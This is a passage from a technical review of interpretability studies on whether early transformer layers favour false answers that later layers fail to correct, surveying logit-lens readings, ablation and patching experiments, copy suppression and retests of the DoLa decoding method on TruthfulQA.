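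*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) tested a 32-layer model on two formats of one numerical comparison question, whose correct answer was 9.8. Under the logit lens, the two runs looked equally uncertain until layer 25. At that layer, the successful run gave "9" a probability of 22.2%, while the failed run gave it 0.3% and ranked "both" first. This is another late divergence, but because "9" would also begin a wrong answer such as 9.11, it shows only when the model began to favor a numerical answer, not when it picked the wrong number.

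### Errors in which the true answer is readable

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) measured how often models have the correct answer available partway through the network when they get a question wrong. The study used 500 PopQA questions and eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three solved examples in each prompt. They counted an error as "readable" if the correct token's best score between 40 and 90% of the network's depth beat the best score of every decoy. The decoys were up to eight answers to other questions of the same type, such as other birthplaces for a question about a birthplace.

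By this test, 23 to 42% of the errors were readable with the logit lens, 33 to 43% with a tuned lens, and 27 to 31% with a classifier trained to pick out correct answers. When the researchers trained the same classifier on random labels, it flagged 10 to 15%, about the rate expected from picking one token out of nine. The three methods often identified different errors as readable, and only 10 to 16% of the errors were readable with all three.

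An answer counts as readable if it outranks the decoys, which is a weaker test than ranking first, as in Jiang and colleagues' counts. Ruscio and Thompson also didn't track the wrong answer through the layers. If the model wrongly answered Seattle, the correct answer, Olympia, could have ranked above the decoys Boston and Denver at mid-depth but below Seattle. The result rules out a simple version of the hypothesis in which the correct answer is absent until the end, but not the version in which it is present and too weak to outrank the wrong one.

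They did measure one source of the wrong answer's advantage, the model's final state averaged over all the questions. This average already favoured the wrong token over the right one in 67 to 82% of errors, and it tended to favour common tokens in general. An early lead for Seattle could come from the same source, which is another reason to include the frequency control described earlier in a layer-by-layer study.

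Huang and colleagues found much less sign of the correct answer in the confident errors they studied. In the instruction-tuned model, the correct answer's first token ranked first in only 3.8% of these errors and below 50th in more than a third. Classifiers trained on the intermediate states did not detect the correct answer either. Both studies use PopQA, so the selection of confident errors may again explain the difference. When a model is confident in a wrong answer, it may often lack the right one, so later layers would have nothing to correct the error with.

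### Early commitment in sound and images

*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* describes the clearest case of an early wrong lead, in Qwen3-Omni, a model with 48 layers. On a multiple-choice question about a roaring animal, the model chose "lion" when it answered from the sound and "wolf" when it answered from its own written caption of the clip. On the 73 clips where it was right from the sound but wrong from the caption, the wrong concept took the lead at a median of 12% of the network's depth, or around layer 6. It took the lead within the first 20% of the depth on 59% of the clips, and before the output layer on 85%.

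These errors match the pattern that the hypothesis predicts, but their cause is different. The caption left out the detail that identified the animal, so the model was guessing between plausible options and had no fact to recall that could have replaced the guess later. With a misconception from the web, the question contains everything needed to answer it, and the true and false answers may both be in the model's training text.

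The depth at which these answers appear is also uncertain. The study relies on the logit lens, and the researchers limit their main claims to the middle layers because early readings are noisy, but 46 of the 73 takeovers fall in the early band. In a separate test with audio input, readings from that band were correct about as often with silence in place of the clip (38%) as with the clip itself (41%), so they mostly reflected the text.

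Correct and incorrect answers first appear at about the same depth in this model. Huang and colleagues found a similar match, but in their models both appeared late. False answers did not reliably appear before true ones in either study. The depth seems to depend more on the model, the task and the method used to read predictions from the layers than on whether the answer is true.

In a second example, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026, *Spotlight and Shadow*) decoded each layer of two vision-language models on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a certain object is in a picture. The shallow layers hallucinated most, with peak rates of 60.9% in LLaVA-1.5 and 44.4% in LLaVA-NeXT. Wu and colleagues explain that in these layers the image encoder's features aren't yet aligned with the language model's own representations, so the layers rely on which words usually occur together.

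High error rates in the shallow layers may mean only that the model can't use the image yet, rather than that it has settled on a false answer, since someone who answered yes-or-no questions without looking at the pictures would also be wrong about half the time. In LLaVA-1.5, the error rate then fell fairly steadily with depth, so the later layers corrected most of the early errors. In LLaVA-NeXT, it fell and rose again, and object recognition accuracy dropped by 11 points after peaking at layer 17. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to learned language patterns that override information from the image. If so, some of the final errors occur because late layers replace a correct interpretation of the image. As with the sound clips, the model could not have learned a false claim about a particular picture, such as that it contains a dog, from people who repeat it.

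### Reading after the answer is already there

One study seems to show the network rejecting the truth in its late layers. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, took 300 questions with one-token answers, such as which number to dial for an ambulance in the United States, and appended either the right answer (911) or a wrong one (999). Marín then used the logit lens at every layer to compare the two tokens:

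commitment = *e*^logit(right) / (*e*^logit(right) + *e*^logit(wrong))

A value of 0.5 means the reading favours neither answer. After a wrong answer, the average fell to 0.08 in both LLaMA-2 13B (at 85% of its depth) and Mistral 7B (at 91%). Marín calls this "active suppression" and suggests that the model retrieves the correct answer, detects the conflict with the text, and lowers the correct answer's probability.

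This is hard to accept because Marín read the state at the last token, which is the answer the experiment has just inserted. At that position, the model is predicting what comes after "999" and is no longer choosing between 911 and 999. A reading there that favours "999" over "911" may be little more than an echo of the input, like those Lys and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B.

The results for correct answers fit this explanation. When Marín inserted 911, commitment rose to between 0.77 and 0.90 late in the network, so in both conditions the reading came to favour the inserted token. A model that only tracked its latest token, without representing which number was correct, would produce the same pattern. The questions without a factual answer could have served as a control, but Marín pooled them with the others when measuring suppression.

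Marín acknowledges that the experiment shows how models process right and wrong continuations, not how they choose between them. Studying the choice would require reading the state one position earlier, at the end of the question, before any of the answer appears. Huang and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Ruscio and Thompson took their readings of the first answer token at that position.

None of these studies compares the true and false answers to each TruthfulQA question at every layer, so each of them tests the hypothesis only in part:

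| Study | Models | What it traced | Result | Bearing on the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Da Silva and colleagues | Ten open models, about 7B to 72B | Average probability of true and false tokens, TruthfulQA | Both stay low, then rise from the same layer | Against a falsehood that is usually probable early; a minority of cases or a small early lead could remain hidden |
| Gao | Six open base models, 7B to 14B | First token of the true answer only, TruthfulQA | Outside the top ten at all intermediate layers on 27 to 93% of questions | Neutral, because the false answer is missing |
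| Huang and colleagues | Mainly Mistral-7B, base and tuned | Final first choice in confident errors and correct answers | Both settle at 85% of the depth or later | Against, for errors about obscure facts |
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama2-7B-chat | Correct and wrong tokens for the same fact | Wrong token early with the tuned lens, late with the logit lens; correct token leads at its peak layer in 31% of failures | Mixed; many of the wrong tokens are probably common words |
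| *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* | One 32-layer model | One numerical comparison in two formats | Runs diverge at layer 25 | Weakly against; a single case |
| Ruscio and Thompson | Eight open models, 1B to 8B | Correct token against decoys, PopQA errors | Readable at mid-depth in 23 to 43% of errors, depending on model and lens | Shows that the truth is often present, but not whether a falsehood led |
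| *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* | Qwen3-Omni | Wrong concept in 73 caption-only errors | Takes over at a median of 12% of the depth | For early commitment, but the input lacked the evidence |
| Wu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT | Hallucination rate at each layer, POPE | Highest in the shallow layers | For early errors, but mostly against their persistence |
| Marín | Four open models, 1.5B to 13B | Right against wrong token after inserting one of them | Reading favours the inserted token in the three larger models | None, because the choice is already over |

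## What happens when layers and attention heads are changed

Testing whether Seattle's lead at layer 10 affects the answer requires an experiment on the running model, because a reading of that layer can show only that the lead exists. Researchers mostly use ablation or activation patching. In ablation, they remove a component's output by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many prompts. In activation patching, they copy an internal state from one run into another and let the remaining layers continue from there.

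### What each method can prove

If setting one attention head's output to zero changes the answer from Seattle to Olympia, the error probably depended on that head. But zeroing may also have done more general damage, because a head's output is rarely close to zero and later layers then receive a state unlike any in training. Replacing the head's output with its average instead of zero reduces this risk. If the answer stays the same, the head may be irrelevant, or later layers may have compensated for its loss, as in the Hydra effect.

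Patching needs a pair of prompts, a "clean" one that the model answers correctly and a "corrupted" one that changes the answer. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, score the result as

restoration = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

where Δ is the right answer's logit minus the average logit of its two strongest rivals. As an invented example, let Δ be 2.0 in the clean run and −1.0 in the corrupted run. If copying one clean state into the corrupted run raises Δ to 0.5, the restoration is 0.5, so that state can make up half the difference. A negative score means that the clean state made things worse.

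Patching detects only what differs between the two runs. If an early layer favours Seattle by the same amount in both, swapping its output changes nothing, even if the error depends on that output. Ablating the layer could reveal the dependence. Patching could therefore miss some of the support for early candidates, which may come from a general preference for common words that is the same in every prompt.

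### Late heads that copy false labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) ran the best-known experiment on late override in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave models up to 40 solved classification examples before each new question. The example labels were all correct in one version and consistently permuted in the other, so that every positive review might be labeled "negative". They used 14 datasets, including sentiment, hate speech and news topics, and adjusted their scoring for a model's general preference for one label.

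False labels in the examples lowered accuracy. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, increasingly chose the specific false label they taught, so its errors weren't just random.

Using the logit lens, Halawi and colleagues found that accuracy was similar with correct and false labels in the early layers, then diverged at what they call critical layers. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that point, accuracy rose with correct labels and fell with false ones. The researchers call the fall "overthinking" because stopping the model early would have given better answers.

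They then zeroed all the layers after a fixed point, or only the attention heads in those layers:

| Model | False labels: full model | Late layers zeroed | Late heads zeroed | Correct labels: full model | Late layers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

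GPT-J gained about ten points with false labels and lost only 1.5 with correct ones. With false labels, GPT2-XL gained about 3 points when its late layers were removed and about 4 when only its late attention heads were removed. The standard errors were about 1.5 points. GPT-NeoX changed by less than a point in either case. But other models support the general pattern. In Llama2-7B, predictions read from layer 19 were more accurate than the full model's on all 14 datasets.

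Zeroing every late layer amounts to a logit-lens reading at the cutoff. Zeroing only the late attention heads is more informative because the late MLPs keep running. In GPT-J, this recovered almost all of the accuracy gain, while zeroing only the late MLPs left accuracy at 38.0%, so the late attention heads caused most of the loss in accuracy.

### How false induction heads work

Halawi and colleagues looked for what they call false induction heads, which find earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. In their toy task, the model sorts words into "plant/vegetable", "sport" and "animal". If the examples label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", then when the model reaches "beet", such a head attends to the labels after those vegetables and raises the score of "sport".

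To find them, they gave each head a prefix-matching score:

score = A_same − A_other / (C − 1)

A_same is the head's total attention to labels that follow examples of the same class as the new word, A_other is its total attention to the other labels, and C is the number of classes. For example, if the new word is a vegetable and a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels after vegetables and a total of 0.2 on the labels after the other two classes, it scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. Scores were low in the early layers and rose around the critical layers.

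The researchers zeroed the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads. This reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with false labels by 38.9% on average over the 14 datasets, and hardly affected accuracy on prompts with correct labels. Zeroing five random heads barely helped. On the toy task, the chosen heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the true label's, while the average difference for random sets of five heads was about zero.

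Halawi and colleagues chose the heads using only the toy task, so the heads' effect on real datasets is good evidence of a general copying mechanism. But this mechanism explains only part of the problem, because more than 60% of the gap remained after they removed the heads. When only half of the example labels were false, removing the same heads cut the gap by about 15%. The researchers suggest that they may have missed other components, or that zeroing the heads itself did some damage.

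In these errors, the model leans toward the right label at mid-depth and toward the false one later, which is the reverse of the order the early-candidate hypothesis predicts. But the falsehood comes from the prompt, which gives the late heads false labels to copy, and not from training. A plain question about the capital of Washington State contains no false answer. The result may apply better to the conspiracy-theorist prompt that lowered GPT-3's truthfulness on TruthfulQA, though that prompt contains false answers to unrelated questions, so the heads have no label to copy directly.

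### Correct counts that don't reach the output

Late layers may also make a right answer less likely when the prompt contains nothing false. Datta and colleagues asked models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families to complete prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, each equally often, and most models did little better than guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1, while LLaMA-3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly across the three numbers.

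The models' internal states contained more information than their answers did. A linear classifier applied to the state at the end of the word recovered the right count with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, on words not used to train it. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information was lost between the two positions.

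To find out where the right count lost, the researchers took about 100 wrong answers and used the logit lens to track a probability gap:

gap = P(model's answer) − P(correct count)

In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the final MLP widened this gap by about 7.5 percentage points, while the final attention heads widened it by only 0.2. In Qwen2.5-3B, the effect was spread across more components, with the second-last MLP adding 4 points, the final attention heads 9 and the final MLP 8. Datta and colleagues conclude that these components suppress the correct answer. They found similar patterns in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and in instruction-tuned versions.

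The gap between the probabilities of the wrong and right counts can widen without the final MLP suppressing the right one. Suppose the MLP raises the wrong count's probability from 0.10 to 0.40 and the right count's from 0.05 to 0.20. The gap grows from 5 to 20 percentage points, even though the right count becomes four times as likely and the ratio between the two probabilities stays the same. The MLP has only made the model more confident that a number comes next. Because the researchers selected cases the model answered incorrectly, any late increase in confidence would tend to widen the gap.

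Tracking the difference between the two logits would separate these cases, and zeroing the final MLP would show whether the model counts better without it. The study is good evidence that the models fail to use a count that a classifier can find, but weaker evidence that the final MLP suppresses that count.

### Values that become readable late

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) studies "procedural hallucinations", in which a model fails to report a value stated in its prompt. A typical prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each, and then asks for KEY1. In the harder versions, the filler repeats the competing value 12 times. There were about 50 possible values, so guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

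With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B often chose a wrong value. On those trials, a linear classifier recovered the right value from the final layer's state 73.9% of the time. With 512 tokens, the model never answered correctly, but the classifier still recovered the right value on 39.0% of the trials where the model had chosen a wrong one.

The depth at which the right value appears doesn't fit the pattern of late layers overriding a right answer. At layer 18, halfway through the network, the classifier recovered the right value on only 8.3% of the 256-token errors. The value seems to reach the answer position in the second half of the network, where a competing answer outranks it. A linear classifier can also find a value that never came close to ranking first in the model's own predictions.

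Karim and colleagues then took states from runs with random filler, which the models handled well, and patched them into runs where the models failed. In their summary, late attention layers restore the right value and late MLPs corrupt it. Attention fits this description fairly well, but the MLPs don't. Patching in the last MLP's output gave a restoration of −0.20 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and −0.19 in Gemma-2-2b-it, but +0.07 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where results for the other late MLPs were also mixed.

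A score of −0.20 means that the MLP's output was less favourable to the right value in the successful run than in the failed run. So the MLP may well work against the right value, but it can't explain why one run failed and the other succeeded. The same reasoning applies to a late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B, which Datta and colleagues cite as suppressive because its restoration was about −0.10 to −0.15.

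Ablation gives clearer evidence for individual heads. Karim and colleagues tested Gemma on a task that asks for the first of several values given to the same key. Removing one head in the final layer raised the right value's margin over its competitor by 0.51 logits, while removing a head three layers earlier lowered it by 0.32. Late heads in the same model can therefore have opposite effects, with one favoring the wrong value and another favoring the right one.

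### Copy suppression

A component that suppresses whichever token is leading could produce those negative patching scores. It would suppress the right answer in a successful run and the wrong answer in a failed one. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head that behaves this way in the second-to-last of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers.

For the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, because words that have appeared once often reappear. In response to this prediction, the head attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which helps "war" become the top prediction. In this case, overriding an early candidate late in the model improves the answer.

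The researchers tested each part of this account against the head's weights:

- For 95.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, a state that predicts the token makes the head attend to that same token more than to any other.
- For 84.7% of tokens, attending to the token makes it one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most.

They also tested the head on ordinary web text by deleting everything it does except copy suppression. If D_kept is the change in the model's predictions after this deletion, and D_removed the change after replacing the head's whole direct output with its average, the share they explained is

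1 − D_kept / D_removed = 76.9%

Both changes are measured as KL divergence from the model's normal predictions. Few language model components have been explained this completely, but the detailed evidence covers one head in a small model. The researchers found signs of similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker ones in the Pythia models.

Copy suppression doesn't distinguish true candidates from false ones. One test sentence mentions John and Mary going to a store and ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the right continuation is "John". Three heads copy "John" to the output, and the suppression head makes "John" less likely, though not enough to change the answer. On ordinary text, the head improves predictions on average, partly by making the model less overconfident.

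The head also works only on tokens that are already in the text. If a prompt ends "Olympia or Seattle" and early layers rank Seattle first, the head could lower Seattle's score. In "The capital of Washington State is", there is no Seattle token for it to attend to. For the same reason, the head would not suppress most misconceptions unless the question mentions the false answer.

Suppression heads also make ablations harder to interpret. Suppose early layers add 3.0 to a copied word's logit and a suppression head subtracts 1.0 in response. Removing the early layers' contribution also stops the suppression, so the logit falls by only 2.0 and the early layers look less important than they were. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three heads that copy "John", later heads made up for part of the loss. The model's two suppression heads accounted for 39% of this compensation, and most of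 the rest came from backup heads, which begin to copy the name when the usual heads stop.

### Replacing the whole state

Gupta and colleagues tested how late in the layers they could replace the model's state with one from a different task and still have the model recover. They ran Pythia-6.9B on a film-review question from SST, took the state at the position where the model produces its answer, and put it into the same layer and position in a run on an MMLU exam question. Then they checked whether the model answered with an exam option (A to D) or with "positive" or "negative".

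When the researchers swapped the states in the early layers, the model still answered the exam question with one of the exam options. When they swapped the states after the transition near the middle of the network, it answered with "positive" or "negative". The other three models behaved similarly. This result doesn't depend on a lens, because the researchers looked only at the final output.

The later layers can rewrite an early state, presumably because their attention heads still read the exam question at the earlier positions, which the swap leaves unchanged. Once the state contains the kind of answer to give, the remaining layers no longer replace it. The rewriting of early states is evidence against the idea that what the early layers put at the answer position usually survives, but the evidence is limited because the early states of the two runs may have been nearly alike. If both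 prompts end with similar words and little context has yet reached the last position, swapping the states changes little.

The test also measures only the type of answer. Seattle and Olympia are both cities, so the test can't show whether a model narrows the answer to "a city" at mid-depth and selects between them much later, or ranks Seattle higher from the start. A more relevant test would swap internal states between two questions that call for the same type of answer and count how often the source question's false answer carries over.

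### Early-site and late-site errors

An error can also begin at the words that name the subject, before anything reaches the answer position. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models*, traced factual errors at both places. They used fill-in-the-blank queries such as "Toulouse is the twin city of" and measured how strongly a model preferred its wrong answer:

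y = log(P(wrong answer) / P(right answer))

Their method reverses the usual patching experiment. They first ran the model normally and saved its states. They then added random noise to the input embeddings, keeping only the noise that lowered *y*, and repeated the noisy run with one original state restored. For example, if *y* is 1.5 normally, 0.2 with noise and 0.9 after they restore one state (invented numbers), restoring that state raises *y*, the preference for the wrong answer, by 0.7.

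The researchers compared the average effect of states from the first half of the network at the subject's first token with that of states from the second half at the end of the prompt. They called an error early-site if the first-half states had the larger average effect, and late-site otherwise. Of 6,097 errors by Llama-2-7B-chat, 31.9% were early-site and 68.1% late-site.

In the typical early-site error, the lower layers fail to retrieve anything useful about the subject. For example, when asked about Orica, an Australian company, the model answered "January" instead of "Australia". Despite its name, this kind of error comes from missing knowledge rather than from a plausible but false early candidate that later layers fail to correct.

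Late-site errors resemble the Seattle example more closely. When asked for a twin city of Toulouse, the model answered "Paris", which has an obvious link to Toulouse, instead of a correct answer such as Bologna or Atlanta. Yu and colleagues measured such links by taking the dot product of the subject's and the answer's input embeddings. In late-site errors, the average was 2.03 for the wrong answer and 0.88 for the right one, compared with 0.85 and 0.40 in early-site errors. The researchers suggest that in late-site errors the upper layers fail to offset a preference that the subject's name already creates.

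So a late-site error may begin with an association that exists before any layer runs. The experiment shows that late components carry the error at the end of the prompt, but they could be using an association from earlier in the network. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the hypothesis, but the link is still a correlation because the researchers didn't weaken the association between Toulouse and Paris to see whether the answer changed. Two input embeddings can also be similar without the subject's state giving the answer a high logit.

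Another measurement suggests that late-site errors come from weak support for the right answer. In these errors, the lower MLPs wrote about as much in the direction of the right answer as they did when the model was correct, but the upper attention heads wrote much less. If the model answers "Paris" because the upper heads give "Bologna" too little support, weakening "Paris" would help only if "Bologna" were the second-ranked answer.

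Common misconceptions may also work differently from these errors. The researchers trained classifiers to detect GPT2-XL's wrong answers from the causal effects of its components. The classifiers were 70.7% accurate on the fill-in-the-blank queries but only 60.8% accurate on TruthfulQA, where guessing gives 50%.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies removes only the early layers' support for a misconception and then measures the final answer. Halawi and colleagues removed late heads, Gupta and colleagues replaced entire states, and Yu and colleagues disturbed the whole input. The experiment that swapped "spider" for "ant" in Claude used the kind of edit needed, but in the middle layers and mostly on questions the models answered correctly.

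The missing experiment would start with misconceptions that a model repeats, and keep those where the false answer's early lead holds up under a second lens and the frequency control described earlier. In the simplest version, the researcher would then cancel that lead. If h is the state at the early layer and d = u(Seattle) − u(Olympia) is the difference between the two unembedding columns, the edited state is

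h′ = h − (h·d / d·d) · d

The dot product of h′ with d is zero, so the two cities get equal scores in a logit-lens reading. The part of the vector at right angles to d stays the same. The later layers then run as usual.

This edit could fail if the early layers represent the two cities along other directions, so the researcher would also need to find the heads and MLPs that create the lead and replace each one's output with its average. Editing only the last position isn't enough, because later heads could copy the same association from the word "Washington". The researcher would also need to run the usual control edit in a random direction, and repeat the procedure on questions that the model answers correctly to count how many of those answers become wrong.

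In the first section's invented example, Seattle led by 3.0 after the early layers and by 0.3 at the output. Cancelling the early lead could have several results, and the share of misconceptions that produce each one is still unknown:

| Final result after the edit | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Olympia leads by about 2.7 | The later layers didn't react. The early lead caused the error, and removing it corrects the answer. |
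| Olympia leads by much more than 2.7 | The later layers had been amplifying the early lead. |
| Seattle still leads by about 0.3 | The later layers rebuilt the support, or had already been replacing it with their own. |
| Another wrong city, such as Tacoma, ranks first | The early lead caused this particular error, but removing it doesn't make the model truthful. |

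## Subtracting an earlier layer's prediction: DoLa and its retests

DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues introduced with the Seattle example, is an easier way to test the hypothesis than editing the running model. The model runs as usual, and DoLa then subtracts an earlier layer's prediction from the final one. If early support for false answers often causes misconceptions, this should make many models more truthful. The 2023 results suggested that it did, but later tests showed that much of the improvement came from the way the answers were scored.

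### The procedure

DoLa repeats six steps for every token:

1. Collect candidate layers. The researcher divides the layers into two to four blocks and uses validation questions to pick one block for each task. Only even-numbered layers count, to save time. In the 32-layer LLaMA-7B, the candidates are either layers 0 to 14 or layers 16 to 30, where layer 0 is the embedding. In models with tied embeddings, the researcher leaves out layer 0, which would mostly echo the current token.
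2. Read a prediction from each candidate by applying the unembedding and the softmax to its state. This is a logit lens without the final normalisation.
3. Select the layer whose prediction differs most from the final one.
4. Subtract that layer's log-probabilities from the final ones.
5. Exclude every token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.
6. Turn the remaining scores into probabilities with a softmax, and pick a token. When the model writes free text, DoLa first applies a repetition penalty of 1.2, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared.

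Step 3 measures the difference between two predictions *p* and *q* by their Jensen-Shannon divergence. With *m* as the average of the two and D as the KL divergence,

JSD(p, q) = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m)

This is zero when the predictions are identical and can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69. If q_N is the final prediction and q_M the one from the selected layer, the score in step 4 is

F(w) = log q_N(w) − log q_M(w)

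The cut-off in step 5 prevents absurd choices. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million gets a score of 6.9, which could be higher than the score of every sensible token. The cut-off also keeps easy tokens from losing out. If both layers give a token a probability of 0.99, its score is about zero, but it is still chosen because every other token falls below the cut-off.

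### When the subtraction changes the answer

Let Δ_N be the true answer's logit minus the false answer's at the output, and Δ_M the same difference at the earlier layer. The softmax denominators cancel, which leaves

F(true) − F(false) = Δ_N − Δ_M

DoLa therefore ranks the true answer above the false one whenever the true answer's odds against the false one rose between the two layers. When the false answer leads at the output, DoLa reverses the order only if that lead shrank from the earlier layer, but any shrinkage is enough. To be chosen, the true answer must also pass the cut-off and outscore every other remaining token.

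In the three invented routes to "Seattle" from the first section, this gives:

| Route | Seattle's lead, earlier layer | Seattle's lead, output | Result with DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early wrong lead carried through | 3.0 | 0.3 | Olympia wins by 2.7 |
| Both answers rise late | 0.0 | 0.3 | Seattle wins by 0.3, as before |
| True answer leads, then loses | −2.0 | 0.3 | Seattle wins by 2.3 |

The same rule can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If Olympia leads Seattle by 3.0 at the earlier layer and by 2.0 at the output, DoLa scores Seattle higher by 1.0. The cut-off doesn't exclude Seattle, because Seattle still has 13.5% of Olympia's probability at the output.

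When DoLa corrects an answer, the false answer's lead must have shrunk between the two layers. This rules out the second and third routes for that pair of layers, but it doesn't show that the early support persisted or that it caused the error. DoLa acts only after the later layers have processed the early state, so it can't show what those layers would have computed without that state.

Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa can't correct misinformation the model acquired in training. If later layers retrieve a popular myth the way they retrieve a fact, the myth's odds rise with depth, and the subtraction strengthens the myth. DoLa can help with a misconception only if the later layers favour the truth more than the earlier layer does.

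### Which layer DoLa selects

The selection rule can fail to select the layer that would correct the error. In an invented example, the final prediction gives Seattle a probability of 0.5, Olympia 0.4 and Tacoma 0.1. One candidate layer gives Seattle 0.9 and the other two cities 0.05 each. Another spreads its probability evenly over LLaMA's 32,000 tokens.

Subtracting the first candidate would correct the answer, because Olympia's probability rose eightfold while Seattle's fell. But DoLa selects the second candidate, because its divergence from the output is about 0.69, close to the maximum, while the first's is only about 0.11. Subtracting the second shifts every token's score by the same amount, so the model still answers Seattle.

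Chuang and colleagues expected the selected layer to vary with the token. They ran LLaMA-7B on news sentences with labelled names and identified the most divergent even-numbered layer for each token. For tokens in names, this was layer 22 or later 58% of the time and the embedding 36% of the time. For other tokens, it was the embedding 76% of the time.

Later studies found much less variety in the layers DoLa selected when it chose within one block. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) report in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* that on TruthfulQA, DoLa selected layer 16 of LLaMA-7B, the lowest in the block, in more than 80% of cases. Gao found that DoLa almost always selected layer 0 or 1 in Qwen2.5-7B, and that the choice had no significant correlation with the layer at which the true answer reached the top ten.

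The layers that worked best on TruthfulQA were also fairly late. In all four LLaMA models that Chuang and colleagues tested, validation favoured the highest block of layers, which starts at layer 16 of 32 in the smallest model and layer 60 of 80 in the largest. When they subtracted one fixed layer throughout, validation picked layer 30 for LLaMA-7B, and the scores were higher than with the usual rule. Subtracting layer 30 keeps only what the last two layers changed, so a gain from it is weak evidence about candidates that form in the early layers.

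### The 2023 scores

Chuang and colleagues reported large gains for LLaMA, a family of open models from early 2023:

| Model | MC1, ordinary → DoLa | MC2, ordinary → DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 |

With DoLa, MC2 rose by 13 to 23 points in all four models, but MC1 hardly changed except in the smallest. The models also ended up with nearly the same MC2, although their scores without DoLa had differed by up to nine points. A missing step in the scoring caused these results.

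### How the scoring rewarded long answers

Chuang and colleagues disclosed in an appendix that they left out the softmax in step 6 for TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions because the scores were higher without it. With the softmax, LLaMA-7B's MC2 score was 52.2 instead of 63.8, while its MC1 score was almost the same, at 31.9.

Da Silva and colleagues explain that the softmax makes such a difference because it changes how an answer's length affects its score. An answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, and extra tokens normally lower it. Without the softmax, DoLa's token scores are usually positive, so extra tokens usually raise the sum.

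The size of this bonus is easy to calculate when the earlier prediction is uniform. Over 32,000 tokens, log q_M is then −10.4 for every token, so subtracting it adds 10.4 points per token to an answer. Here is an example with two invented options:

| Option | Tokens | Average log-probability per token | Ordinary score | DoLa score without softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 12 | −1.5 | −18.0 | 106.8 |
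| False | 6 | −1.2 | −7.2 | 55.2 |

By the ordinary score, the false option is about 49,000 times as likely as the true one. Without the softmax, the true option scores much higher, but only because it is longer. Applying the softmax to each token's scores removes this length bonus and restores the original order. As Marín observed, TruthfulQA's true answers tend to be longer than its false ones, so a length bonus raises the benchmark score.

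Da Silva and colleagues confirmed this with a control that uses no earlier layer. They shifted the final logits so that the smallest was zero, added 20 to each, and summed them without a softmax. LLaMA-7B's MC2 rose to 61.5, almost the same as the 61.8 they got from DoLa without the softmax. Chuang and colleagues reported a similar result in their own appendix. LLaMA-7B's MC2 was 61.7 when they subtracted only the embedding layer's prediction, which depends on just the current token.

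### The retest on ten models

With the softmax restored, Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models, giving each six solved questions in the prompt. They searched over blocks of layers and cut-offs and reported the combination with the highest MC1, which favours DoLa. The last two columns give the scores with the length bonus:

| Model | MC1, ordinary → DoLa | MC2, ordinary → DoLa | MC2, DoLa without softmax | MC2, constant added, no earlier layer |
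|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.7 → 31.8 | 40.6 → 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 22.5 → 26.1 | 37.2 → 52.5 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 28.5 → 28.9 | 43.4 → 43.9 | 62.4 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.0 → 31.7 | 48.8 → 48.8 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6 → 31.6 | 48.1 → 48.2 | 62.8 | 64.3 |
| OLMo 7B | 25.1 → 25.1 | 39.6 → 39.5 | 61.2 | 51.9 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 64.7 | 66.2 |
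| Llama 2 70B | 35.0 → 34.0 | 52.4 → 53.7 | 47.5 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.8 → 35.4 | 58.2 → 55.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44.2 → 39.2 | 62.6 → 46.0 | 57.0 | 68.0 |

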